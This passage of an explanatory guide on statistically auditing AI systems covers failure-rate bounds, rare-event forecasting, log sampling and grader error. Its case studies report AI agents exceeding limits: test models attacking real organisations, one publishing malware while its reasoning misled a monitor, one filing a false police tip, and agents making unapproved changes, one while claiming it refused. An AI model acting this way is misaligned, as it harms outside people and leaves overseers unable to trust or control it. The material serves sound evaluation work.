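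If the developer repairs the fault, the count starts again, because the repaired system is a different one. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the software for a long time without failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair.

How much a single failure should worry an auditor depends on how common failures would be in a bad system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful answers at some rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. The test has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a test with no harmful answers multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is barely any evidence for the lower one. One harmful answer multiplies those odds by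 1.54, which is somewhat stronger evidence for the higher rate.

If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate to about a fourteenth of their previous value. Kaur correctly concludes that a clean result then outweighs a single failure, but both results are evidence for the lower rate. A model with a rate of 1% would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so seeing only one cuts the odds of the higher rate to about a seventh.

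A failure that someone can reproduce also shows that the system is capable of the harmful act, which, as Kaur notes, is a separate question from how often it fails. No number of clean runs can show that the system is incapable of the act.

### When the bound does not hold

The formulas assume independent runs, representative cases, an unchanged system and correct grading. Here is what happens to 300 clean runs and their bound of 1% when one of these assumptions fails:

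| Assumption | How it might fail | What the 300 clean runs then show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent runs | The auditor ran 30 cases ten times each, and repeats of a case always agree | Failure rate below 9.5%, as with 30 runs |
| Representative cases | The sample has no requests in a foreign currency | Nothing about those requests |
| Unchanged system | The provider replaced the model after run 250 | Failure rate of the current system below 5.8%, as with 50 runs |
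| Correct grading | The grader notices only half of all failures | Failure rate below about 2% |

A sample with no failures gives the auditor little help in checking these assumptions. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* reports on children who had the same dental treatment several times. Because no adverse events occurred, the researchers could not estimate how strongly the results of one child's treatments were correlated, so they calculated the bound for three assumed values, from no correlation to complete correlation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

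The assumptions are harder to meet with agents, which take many steps and may get several attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical limits on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task within a given number of attempts. It warns against treating these limits as unconditional safety claims, because they rest on modelling assumptions that audits do not test.

Developers' published results often leave out what a reader needs for the calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports of zero or near-zero failures from AI developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks that the model had up to 30 attempts to solve, so neither number can be used directly as *n* in the formula. Some claims gave no total, and a reported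 "0%" may be rounded, because four failures in 1,000 runs also round to 0%.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Reliability engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours before its first failure. Testing one copy until it failed would therefore take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take about 114 years.

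Engineers had hoped to shorten the test by removing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs had cut one program's failure probability per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

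Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and to use the output that most versions agree on. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A tester would therefore have to run the combined system for as long as before to show that joint failures are rare enough. An operator who uses one AI model to check another has the same problem.

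Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half, so someone who wants even odds that a program will run for another billion hours without failing must first watch it do so for a billion hours. A good record with earlier products adds little. If all *n* of a developer's earlier products succeeded, the same reasoning gives the next one a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success. After ten successes, there is still one chance in 12 that the next product will not succeed.

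These results limit AI audits less than one would expect from the huge numbers. Flight software handles inputs in real time and had to be tested at the same speed. In one of Butler and Finelli's calculations, a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test needs only 1.3 years of testing to show that it meets the same requirement. An auditor can also run many copies of a chatbot at once, so 30,000 runs may be feasible. But *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that it takes about three billion clean runs to show a failure probability below one in a billion.

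By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, but had shifted the doubt to whether the simulation and the marking of results could be trusted. A grader that raises one false alarm per million runs would report 3,000 failures in three billion runs of a perfect system. They also rejected the fixed limits on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, that readers had attributed to their earlier article. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can afford to collect.

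Another response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini described a guideline for the UK nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection has to get it from separate safety mechanisms. The shop could likewise deny the assistant access to customers' addresses.

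### How earlier evidence can shorten the test

The calculations so far start from ignorance. An auditor who already has good reason to trust a system should need fewer runs, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, worked out how many fewer. They ask for one prior belief: the assessor's confidence *θ* that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal *ε*. They then make the most pessimistic assumption compatible with it. For a test without failures, this means that the system is either exactly at the goal or only just worse than the acceptance threshold *p*. After *n* clean runs, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the threshold is

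*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

They applied this to the claim that self-driving cars cause fatal accidents no more often than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The ordinary method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than humans needs 69 million. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million, more than the ordinary method requires, because their method uses the worst case for everything the assessor does not know.

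For the refund assistant, with a threshold of 1% and a goal of 0.01%, 90% prior confidence would reduce the required runs from 299 to 76. With 95% prior confidence, the formula requires no runs at all, because the assessor already believes the conclusion. The smaller sample is therefore only as justified as the prior belief, and an auditor should report the evidence for that belief along with the sample. The pessimistic assumption also means that the assessor can never claim a failure rate lower than the goal, however long the test.

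In Zhao and colleagues' example, the confidence comes mainly from simple safety systems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify in conventional ways. Zhao and colleagues do not expect it to come from the machine-learning parts, whose design nobody can yet prove correct. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adopts the method and requires the tested software to be the same version that the claim covers.

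Auditors can also replace part of the sample with proof. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes a tool that analyzes a program's code to prove that some inputs cannot cause a failure, and then tests the rest. If the unproved inputs make up 1% of uses, a tester who samples only from them needs a hundredth as many runs. This kind of proof doesn't work on a language model's own answers, but it may work on the ordinary code around the model. For example, if the payment software rejects any refund larger than the original order, the auditor can verify that rule instead of sampling for violations.

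Prior confidence matters even more when runs may influence one another. For example, a self-driving car may make several mistakes in a row when conditions suddenly change. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this possibility and find that an assessor needs a certain level of confidence that the system is reliable enough before testing begins. Below that level, continued success eventually reduces the assessor's confidence. One reason is that a system whose failures come in clusters would also produce long stretches of success between them.

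### Forecasting failures that the sample does not contain

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen 2,500 times a day, yet an auditor who saw no failures in 10,000 runs could not tell it from one that never happens.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each case. A single answer is either harmful or not, but a query that has just produced a harmless answer may have a 1% chance of producing a harmful one next time. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It is the per-case failure probability for one chosen kind of failure. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities,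 so the method forecasts how high these will go:

1. Collect a sample of queries, typically 100 to 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will meet in use.
2. Measure the elicitation probability *q* of each one.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *q*).
4. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, note the share of queries in the sample that score at least as high. Plotted against the scores, the logarithms of these shares should lie close to a straight line.
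5. Extend the line. To forecast the riskiest of 100,000 queries, find the score that only one query in 100,000 should reach, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line means that −log *q* for the riskiest query shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. −log *q* therefore falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 0.2%, the riskiest of 100,000 will have 1.7%, and the riskiest of a million will have 6.5%. A user who sent that last query 20 times would probably get the harmful answer at least once.

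We can expect a line because of a theorem about extremes. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a large sample follows one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that for these scores it follows the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives a straight line on such a plot. The theorem does not guarantee that this is the right distribution, or that the sample is large enough to have reached the straight part, so the method needs to be checked in tests.

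### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests were controlled experiments that used no real traffic. They covered instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used samples of up to 1,000 to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both now old, and the versions of each from before safety training.

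The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is dangerous because it would falsely reassure a developer. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. But the main method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that were not within a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. An auditor could use such a forecast to decide where to look harder, but it is too rough to show that a system meets a threshold.

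Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when every query runs once. If query *i* has elicitation probability *q*ᵢ, this is

1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is very risky. With 10,000 queries that each have a one in 10,000 chance of failure, it is 63%. The forecasts here covered up to 500,000 queries, and those made from samples of 1,000 were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

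The longest forecasts in these experiments covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the sample. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries but could not check this. They also drew the sample and the later queries from the same source, but in real use, attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and users find new purposes for a model.

### What access the forecasts need

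In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the elicitation probability by choosing one harmful sentence and multiplying the model's probabilities for its tokens. The result is the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. This takes one pass through the model and can detect a chance of one in a billion. But an auditor who receives only ordinary outputs cannot do this, because it requires the model's probabilities for text that the model did not write. The calculation also leaves out every other wording of the same instructions.

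With ordinary outputs, an auditor has to repeat each query many times and count the harmful answers. Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 answers per query, or 500 where harmful answers were rare. The forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries, but they were much closer, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no query in the sample had an elicitation probability above 50% but the riskiest query in the larger set did, the forecast was also above 50% in 75% of cases.

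This version takes 100,000 runs for a sample of 1,000 queries at 100 answers each. An auditor could instead use those runs to test 100,000 different cases and, if none failed, claim a failure rate below 3 in 100,000 without assuming a straight-line trend. The forecast also needs about ten queries that have each produced at least one harmful answer, so an auditor who has seen no failures cannot use it without access to the model's probabilities. It is most useful when the model is about to serve many more queries than anyone could test and a few queries in the sample already produce occasional harmful answers.

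### Estimating one rare output

Liu and colleagues address the narrower problem of estimating the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, concentrates its sampling on answers that have started to turn harmful. Researchers in physics and chemistry have used it since the 1990s to simulate rare events such as protein folding.

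Suppose the auditor starts eight answers to the same prompt, each with a weight of 1/8, and pauses them after a few tokens. Seven look harmless and one looks risky. The auditor replaces the risky answer with four copies, which split its weight of 1/8, so each carries 1/32. The auditor also replaces the seven harmless answers with four random draws from them, which split their combined weight of 7/8, so each carries 7/32. The model then continues all eight in its normal way, and the auditor can pause and regroup them as often as necessary. If two of the risky copies end in a harmful answer and nothing else does, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 2/32, or about 6%.

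Because every group keeps its total weight, the estimate is correct on average however the auditor forms the groups, but a poor grouping makes individual estimates erratic. In one test, a small model that writes children's stories had about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of continuing a certain story in a toxic way. With the budget of 14,336 answers, ordinary sampling would usually have found no toxic story. The best grouping, which used the model's internal activations early in the story and a toxicity score later, needed fewer than half as many answers as ordinary sampling for the same precision. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed more than twice as many as ordinary sampling, because the first few words of a story seldom show whether it will turn toxic.

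Even with the best grouping, the estimates varied between attempts by more than the probability being estimated, so an auditor would have to average many attempts. The method was also tested on larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, with requests for harmful content. For three kinds of request with true rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, the average estimates were within 14% to 26% of those rates.

An auditor who changes the definition of harm halfway through can reuse the stored answers instead of starting again. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as toxic, they estimated the new probability from the same stories, with errors of about 1% to 3% for most groupings. Rival methods steer the model towards one kind of harmful answer, and their errors rose to about 60% under the widest definition.

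The best grouping requires access to the model's internal activations, which developers of commercial models rarely give to outsiders. An auditor without this access can group the answers by a harm score alone, but still needs to be able to stop an answer partway and have the model continue it several times. The method covers one prompt at a time, so it does not give a failure rate for a population of uses. It could supply elicitation probabilities for Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which need accurate values for only the ten riskiest queries in the sample.

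## Sampling deployment records and judging each outcome

The formulas for failure rates assume that the sample represents the uses in question and that someone marked each outcome correctly. Suppose the refund assistant handles 10,000 requests a month, including 500 in a foreign currency, and the auditor has time to check 500 of the 10,000 against the refund policy. The auditor can choose the sample at random, take extra requests from a group that seems risky, or search for requests that seem to have gone wrong.

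### Random samples, weighted samples and searches

In a random sample, every request has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample is a direct estimate of the failure rate. But 500 random requests would include only about 25 in a foreign currency, too few to estimate their failure rate well.

An auditor who suspects the foreign-currency requests can check 200 of them and 300 of the other 9,500. Say 20 of the 200 fail, and 3 of the 300. The raw count is 23 failures in 500, or 4.6%, which is far too high because the sample has many more foreign-currency requests than the shop's real traffic. The auditor has to weight each group by its share of real use. If group *g* makes up a share *W*₉ of all uses, and a share *p*₉ of its sampled outcomes fail, the estimated failure rate is

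*p* = Σ *W*₉*p*₉

which here gives 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.45%. The auditor also gets a usable figure for foreign-currency requests alone. The cost is a less stable overall estimate, because each ordinary request in the sample now stands for about 32 real ones. One more failure among the 300 would have raised the estimate from 1.45% to 1.77%.

Weighting works only if every request has a nonzero chance of selection and the auditor knows that chance. If the auditor excludes gift refunds from the sample, weighting the other requests cannot correct for the omission.

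A search for likely failures gives only a minimum failure rate. Suppose the auditor looks for customers who wrote back angrily, gets 50 requests, and finds that the assistant got 40 of them wrong. At least 40 of that month's 10,000 requests failed, or 0.4%, but the auditor does not know how many failures the search missed. The 80% failure rate among the search results is not an estimate of the assistant's overall failure rate. Searches are still useful for rare harms, since a leak that happens once in 120,000 requests will almost never turn up in a sample of 500. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor can also check a random sample of the requests that the search did not return, then weight the results from each group by its share of all requests.

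### A court-ordered sample of ChatGPT conversations

In their copyright case against OpenAI, the *New York Times* and other news organisations sought ChatGPT's logs as evidence of whether it reproduced their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million logs with identifying details removed. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, OpenAI had proposed to search for the conversations that involved the plaintiffs and produce only those. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Because the plaintiffs get the whole sample, they don't have to trust OpenAI's search, and they can look for copied passages in conversations that never mention a newspaper and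 count the conversations without any copying.

Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that Wang considered 20 million logs a small sample of the "tens of billions" that OpenAI stores. But the precision of an estimated rate depends much more on the sample's size than on its share of the total. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduced an article, 20 million randomly chosen conversations would contain about 200 such cases, and seldom fewer than 170 or more than 230.

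That calculation assumes a random sample and covers only the logs that still existed. Thurrott's *OpenAI Must Turn Over ChatGPT Logs in New York Times Case* reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted. The news organisations asked for sanctions in July 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs. If the deleted conversations differed from the others, no sample of the remaining logs, however large, can recover the original rate.

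In March 2026, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before the company added a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An auditor would estimate separate rates of reproduction for the periods before and after the filter, since the filter changed that behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* reports that by September 2026 the parties were arguing before Stein over whether training on the articles was fair use.

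### Anthropic's search of its test records

In 2026, Anthropic carried out a much larger search, mostly of records from testing and training rather than public use. In some of its cybersecurity tests, models had to break into a fictional target and had been told that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access, and some attacked real organisations.

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July. It scanned about 141,000 from cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent to search them because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. On 30 July, it reported three incidents, the earliest from April. The search had missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and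 found a fourth incident, which took place in January, at least two months before the earliest one already reported.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

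That is a narrower finding than "there were no other incidents". The search could report a case only if its transcript was among the 481 million and showed a sign of internet access that the first stage recognised. Claude then had to flag it as suspicious, and someone had to judge it at least as severe as the first four.

Finding all four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search was thorough. A search that catches half of all such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so we can infer little from them about how well the search would find other kinds of incidents.

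Checking a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside would not help much either. If a sample of 3,000 contained no incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate would be 0.1%, which still allows for about 470,000 incidents. Ruling out more than ten incidents would take a sample of about 140 million transcripts with none. A more practical test is to plant varied, realistic invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many get through each stage.

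The size of the search can also make the incidents seem rarer than they were. They involved seven runs, because one incident happened in four runs of the same test. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Six of the seven runs were in the first scan, where the rate was about one in 23,500. Neither number is the rate for tests that were actually connected to the internet. Calculating that rate would require a count of those tests.

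Anthropic had worded an earlier finding more precisely. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, reported on recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations run inside its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no examples of a model breaking the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden resources outside. It did find models using misconfigured sandboxes. An auditor whose search finds nothing should likewise state which records the search covered and which behaviour it looked for.

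### What the records leave out

A month after its statement about "similar or worse severity", Anthropic disclosed less severe cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages during a test. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip, posing as a witness who had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene.

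*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (The Pulse of NH) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip either, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that after Anthropic told them, the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

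No investigator had read the tip, so nobody could complain about it, and an auditor who started from complaints would have missed it. Even an auditor who read the transcript would have needed the right standard. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not prohibit submitting forms, so a grader who applied them literally might have passed the run.

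Records of ordinary use have similar gaps:

| Gap | Example from the refund shop | What the auditor can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses that nobody logged | The logging software crashed for a weekend | Compare the number of logs with an independent count, such as refunds in the bank records |
| Harm that appears later | The assistant approves a refund, but sends it to a closed account | Wait a fixed time after each request before grading it |
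| People who never complain | A customer believes a wrong refusal and gives up | Sample from all refusals, including those that nobody appealed |

Delayed harm makes recent months look safer than earlier ones. If it takes six weeks to discover the assistant's wrong payments, an auditor who grades last week's requests will miss almost all the errors in them.

### Checking what an agent changed

An agent usually ends a run with a message about what it did. A grader can read that message or do a state check, which compares the records the agent could alter with their state before the run. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, shows how much the results of these two methods can differ. His benchmark, AgentRelBench, gives AI agents office tasks in a simulated company. To grade each run without an AI model, a program compares the whole database with its starting state, row by row, and marks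 any change outside the task's permitted scope as damage if it cannot properly be undone.

In one task, the agent must not change a computer system until a review board approves the change. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs and said it had refused. A grader who read only its messages would have recorded 12 safe refusals. The behaviour was mostly confined to this model. Two other models, which Khurdi chose in advance as a test, did damage in a combined 16 runs and claimed to have refused in only one of them.

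A program that checks the database can also miss damage if it checks too few of the records. The simulated company came with its own checker, which for this task checked whether an incident had been reopened and whether the change still had the right status. Among the runs of three models that Khurdi had kept for the final test, 20 did damage, and the checker passed 18 of them. In those 18, the agent left the status alone but altered something else without permission, such as the change's description or a note on the incident. Some auditors would consider an unauthorised note much less serious than an unapproved change, so part of this disagreement is about what should count as damage.

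Khurdi's method can understate severity because it rates each run by its worst single change, regardless of how many changes there were. One agent reassigned 189 cases that it should not have touched, and the run was still rated "low".

State checks are harder in real use. Staff and other programs edit the same database while the agent works, so the auditor needs a log of who made each change. Some effects, like the false tip, are in records that the operator does not hold. And if a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the advice does not change any database, so a person or an AI model has to read the answer.

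An AI grader that reads an agent's reasoning may excuse harmful actions that the agent justifies there. In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software to a real public registry while writing repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic later ran one of its AI monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the activity as permitted. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Reasoning can also help a grader find harm. The same monitor would have caught another incident, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. An auditor can have the grader mark each run with and without the reasoning, then examine the runs where the marks differ.

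### Correcting for grader error

A grader can miss a real failure or flag an acceptable outcome. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outcomes that it passes. Suppose a system has a true failure rate of 0.1%, and its grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Among 100,000 outcomes, 100 are failures, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 acceptable outcomes, or 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged outcomes, about 8%, are real failures.

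The same grader does much better when failures are common:

| True failure rate | Share of outcomes flagged | Share of flagged outcomes that are real failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 3% | 3.7% | 74% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.9% |

The share of outcomes flagged hardly falls below 1% however safe the system is, because that is the rate of false alarms. If *p* is the true failure rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the grader flags a share

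*r* = *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)

of all outcomes. Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

With *r* at 1.089%, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89, which returns the true rate of 0.1%.

The correction depends on accurate values of *s* and *c*, and when failures are rare, a small error in the specificity makes the corrected rate badly wrong. If the specificity is 99% but the auditor uses 99.1%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, twice the true rate, and if the auditor uses 98.9%, it is negative. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 outcomes already known to be acceptable, and the remaining uncertainty is still as large as the failure rate.

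It is usually better to have a person recheck every flagged outcome. In the example, the person would examine 1,089 outcomes and confirm 90 failures, then check a random sample of the 98,911 outcomes that the grader passed. If a sample of 3,000 contains no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 99 failures that the grader missed. The system therefore failed between 90 and about 189 times in 100,000, a rate between 0.09% and 0.19%. This method requires about 4,100 human checks.

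The formula also assumes that the grader catches every kind of failure equally well, but the simulated company's checker did not. Across all the results Khurdi released for the review-board task, it caught all 37 damaging runs that altered the change's status and none of the 21 that did not. Its sensitivity therefore depended on which model it was grading, and was 10% on the three models kept for the final test but 51% across all seven models whose results on this task Khurdi reports. An auditor who measured sensitivity on one group of models and used it to correct the results of another could be wrong by a factor of five.

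Anthropic trusts comparisons between two conditions more than an absolute rate from a single AI grader, and the formula shows why. When the same grader marks both conditions, the false alarms largely cancel, and the difference between the two flagged shares is

*r*₁ − *r*₂ = (*s* + *c* − 1)(*p*₁ − *p*₂)

With the grader above, a true difference of one percentage point appears as 0.89 percentage points. The comparison is misleading if the grader errs more often in one condition than in the other, for instance because one model writes more persuasive excuses.

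### Consistent grades and valid grades

An AI grader is usually also a language model, so it may pass an outcome on one attempt and flag the same outcome on the next. An auditor should record the grader's version and settings, and grade some outcomes several times to measure how often its marks change. Otherwise, the auditor may attribute a difference between two runs to the system when it came from the grader.

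Taking a majority vote of several grades reduces this variation but does not necessarily reduce errors, because it favors the grader's most common verdict, which may be wrong. Suppose a grader passes a certain wrong refusal 70% of the time. A single grade catches the mistake 30% of the time, but a majority of three independent grades catches it only 22% of the time.

In *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards*, Kong and Cao (2026) found an extreme case of consistent but worthless grades. Their audit procedure, CORA, uses an AI model to score how much a web page repeats itself, and releases the scores only if the model passes a series of checks. In the first test, a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored seven versions of a shopping page, with different kinds of repetition added at low or high levels. The prompt included an example answer in which every score was 0 or 100.

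All 77 outputs copied the example's pattern. When the researchers scored each of the seven pages twice at temperature zero, the two outputs matched character for character. The model also nearly always identified the page's target correctly, though the prompt made that answer nearly obvious. But its scores did not change when the page changed, so CORA withheld them.

The researchers then removed the numerical example and asked for ratings of low, medium or high on 42 new pages. Repeated outputs were again identical for every page, but the model put neighbouring levels of repetition in the right order in only 11 of 108 comparisons. A second small model also gave identical repeated outputs for every page, but never returned a valid rating. The researchers used small models and artificial pages, and no human scored the pages for comparison, so the results do not show how accurate a stronger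 AI grader would be.

An auditor can test any grader by changing a detail that should change the mark. For example, the auditor could take a conversation in which the refund assistant correctly refused a refund because the customer had missed the deadline, and move the purchase date so that the refusal becomes wrong. A grader that passes both versions is not checking the date, even if it gives each version the same mark every time.

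## Running the same case repeatedly

Even a correct grade covers only one run, so an auditor who sees one gift refund go through can't tell that the refund assistant fails on that case half the time. If a case fails with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that *k* runs all come out clean is the miss rate:

(1 − *p*)ᵏ

Khurdi tested whether office agents wait for a review board's approval. Claude Opus 4.6 made an unauthorised change in 5 of 32 runs, which gives a realistic value for *p* of 0.156. At that rate, one run misses the failure 84% of the time, and four runs miss it about half the time. It takes about 18 runs to bring the miss rate below 5%.

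The figure of 18 is uncertain, because five failures in 32 runs are compatible with a failure probability anywhere from 5.3% to 32.8%. The auditor might need as few as eight runs or as many as 55. An auditor planning a test doesn't know *p* at all, and has to choose the smallest per-case failure probability worth catching. If that is 10%, each case needs 29 runs.

### What AgentRelBench found

Khurdi built AgentRelBench to find out whether an agent that does damage on a task does it every time. If it did, one run per task would be enough to find the dangerous tasks. The experiment covered nine models, 20 tasks and 2,128 runs, all at temperature 0.6. Each run began with a fresh copy of the simulated company's database, so no run could affect the next, and a state check determined whether the agent had done damage. Most tasks got eight runs per model, six got 16, and the review-board task got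 32 on three of the models.

Khurdi used four models to develop the tasks. Before running three others, he wrote down which results would confirm each claim and which would count against it. He added the last two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, as an exploratory step. Newer models have since replaced most of the nine.

The review-board task produced damage in every model family. The last two columns below take each observed rate as the true one:

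| Model | Runs with damage | Chance that one run misses it | Runs needed for a miss rate below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 of 16 | 25% | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 of 32 | 63% | 7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4 of 16 | 75% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 32 | 84% | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 of 32 | 88% | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 16 | 94% | 47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 16 | 94% | 47 |

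Different companies served the models, and Khurdi saw signs that the choice of provider affected the rates, so the rates don't rank the models by safety. They are also rough, since Qwen3 32B did damage in three of eight pilot runs and then in one of 16 later runs.

No model did damage on every run of any task. The highest rate was 12 runs in 16. Among the development models, 13 combinations of a model and a task produced damage at least once, and a single run of one of these would have missed it 80% of the time on average. The three held-out models had five such combinations, with an average miss rate of 57.5%. Khurdi reports this second average as underpowered because he had required at least eight combinations for a confirmation. Weighting each combination by its number of damaging runs lowers the average to 49.4%, just under the 50% his criterion required.

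Both averages probably understate the problem, because they include only combinations that did damage in at least one observed run. With eight runs, the lowest damage rate that can be recorded for such a combination is one in eight, so no miss rate among the 13 could exceed 87.5%. A combination that does damage in 1% of runs has a 92% chance of doing none in eight runs and being left out of the average, although a single run would miss the damage 99% of the time.

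No task failed every time, but Khurdi designed the tasks so that agents would fail some of the time, and predicted intermediate failure rates for 16 of the 20. He could not have answered his question with tasks that always or never fail, but this design means that the results don't show how common intermediate rates are in ordinary use. All the runs also took place in one simulated environment at one temperature. There were few failing cases, and by the zero-failure bound, finding no always-fail cases among the five held-out ones is still consistent with up to 45% of such cases failing every time.

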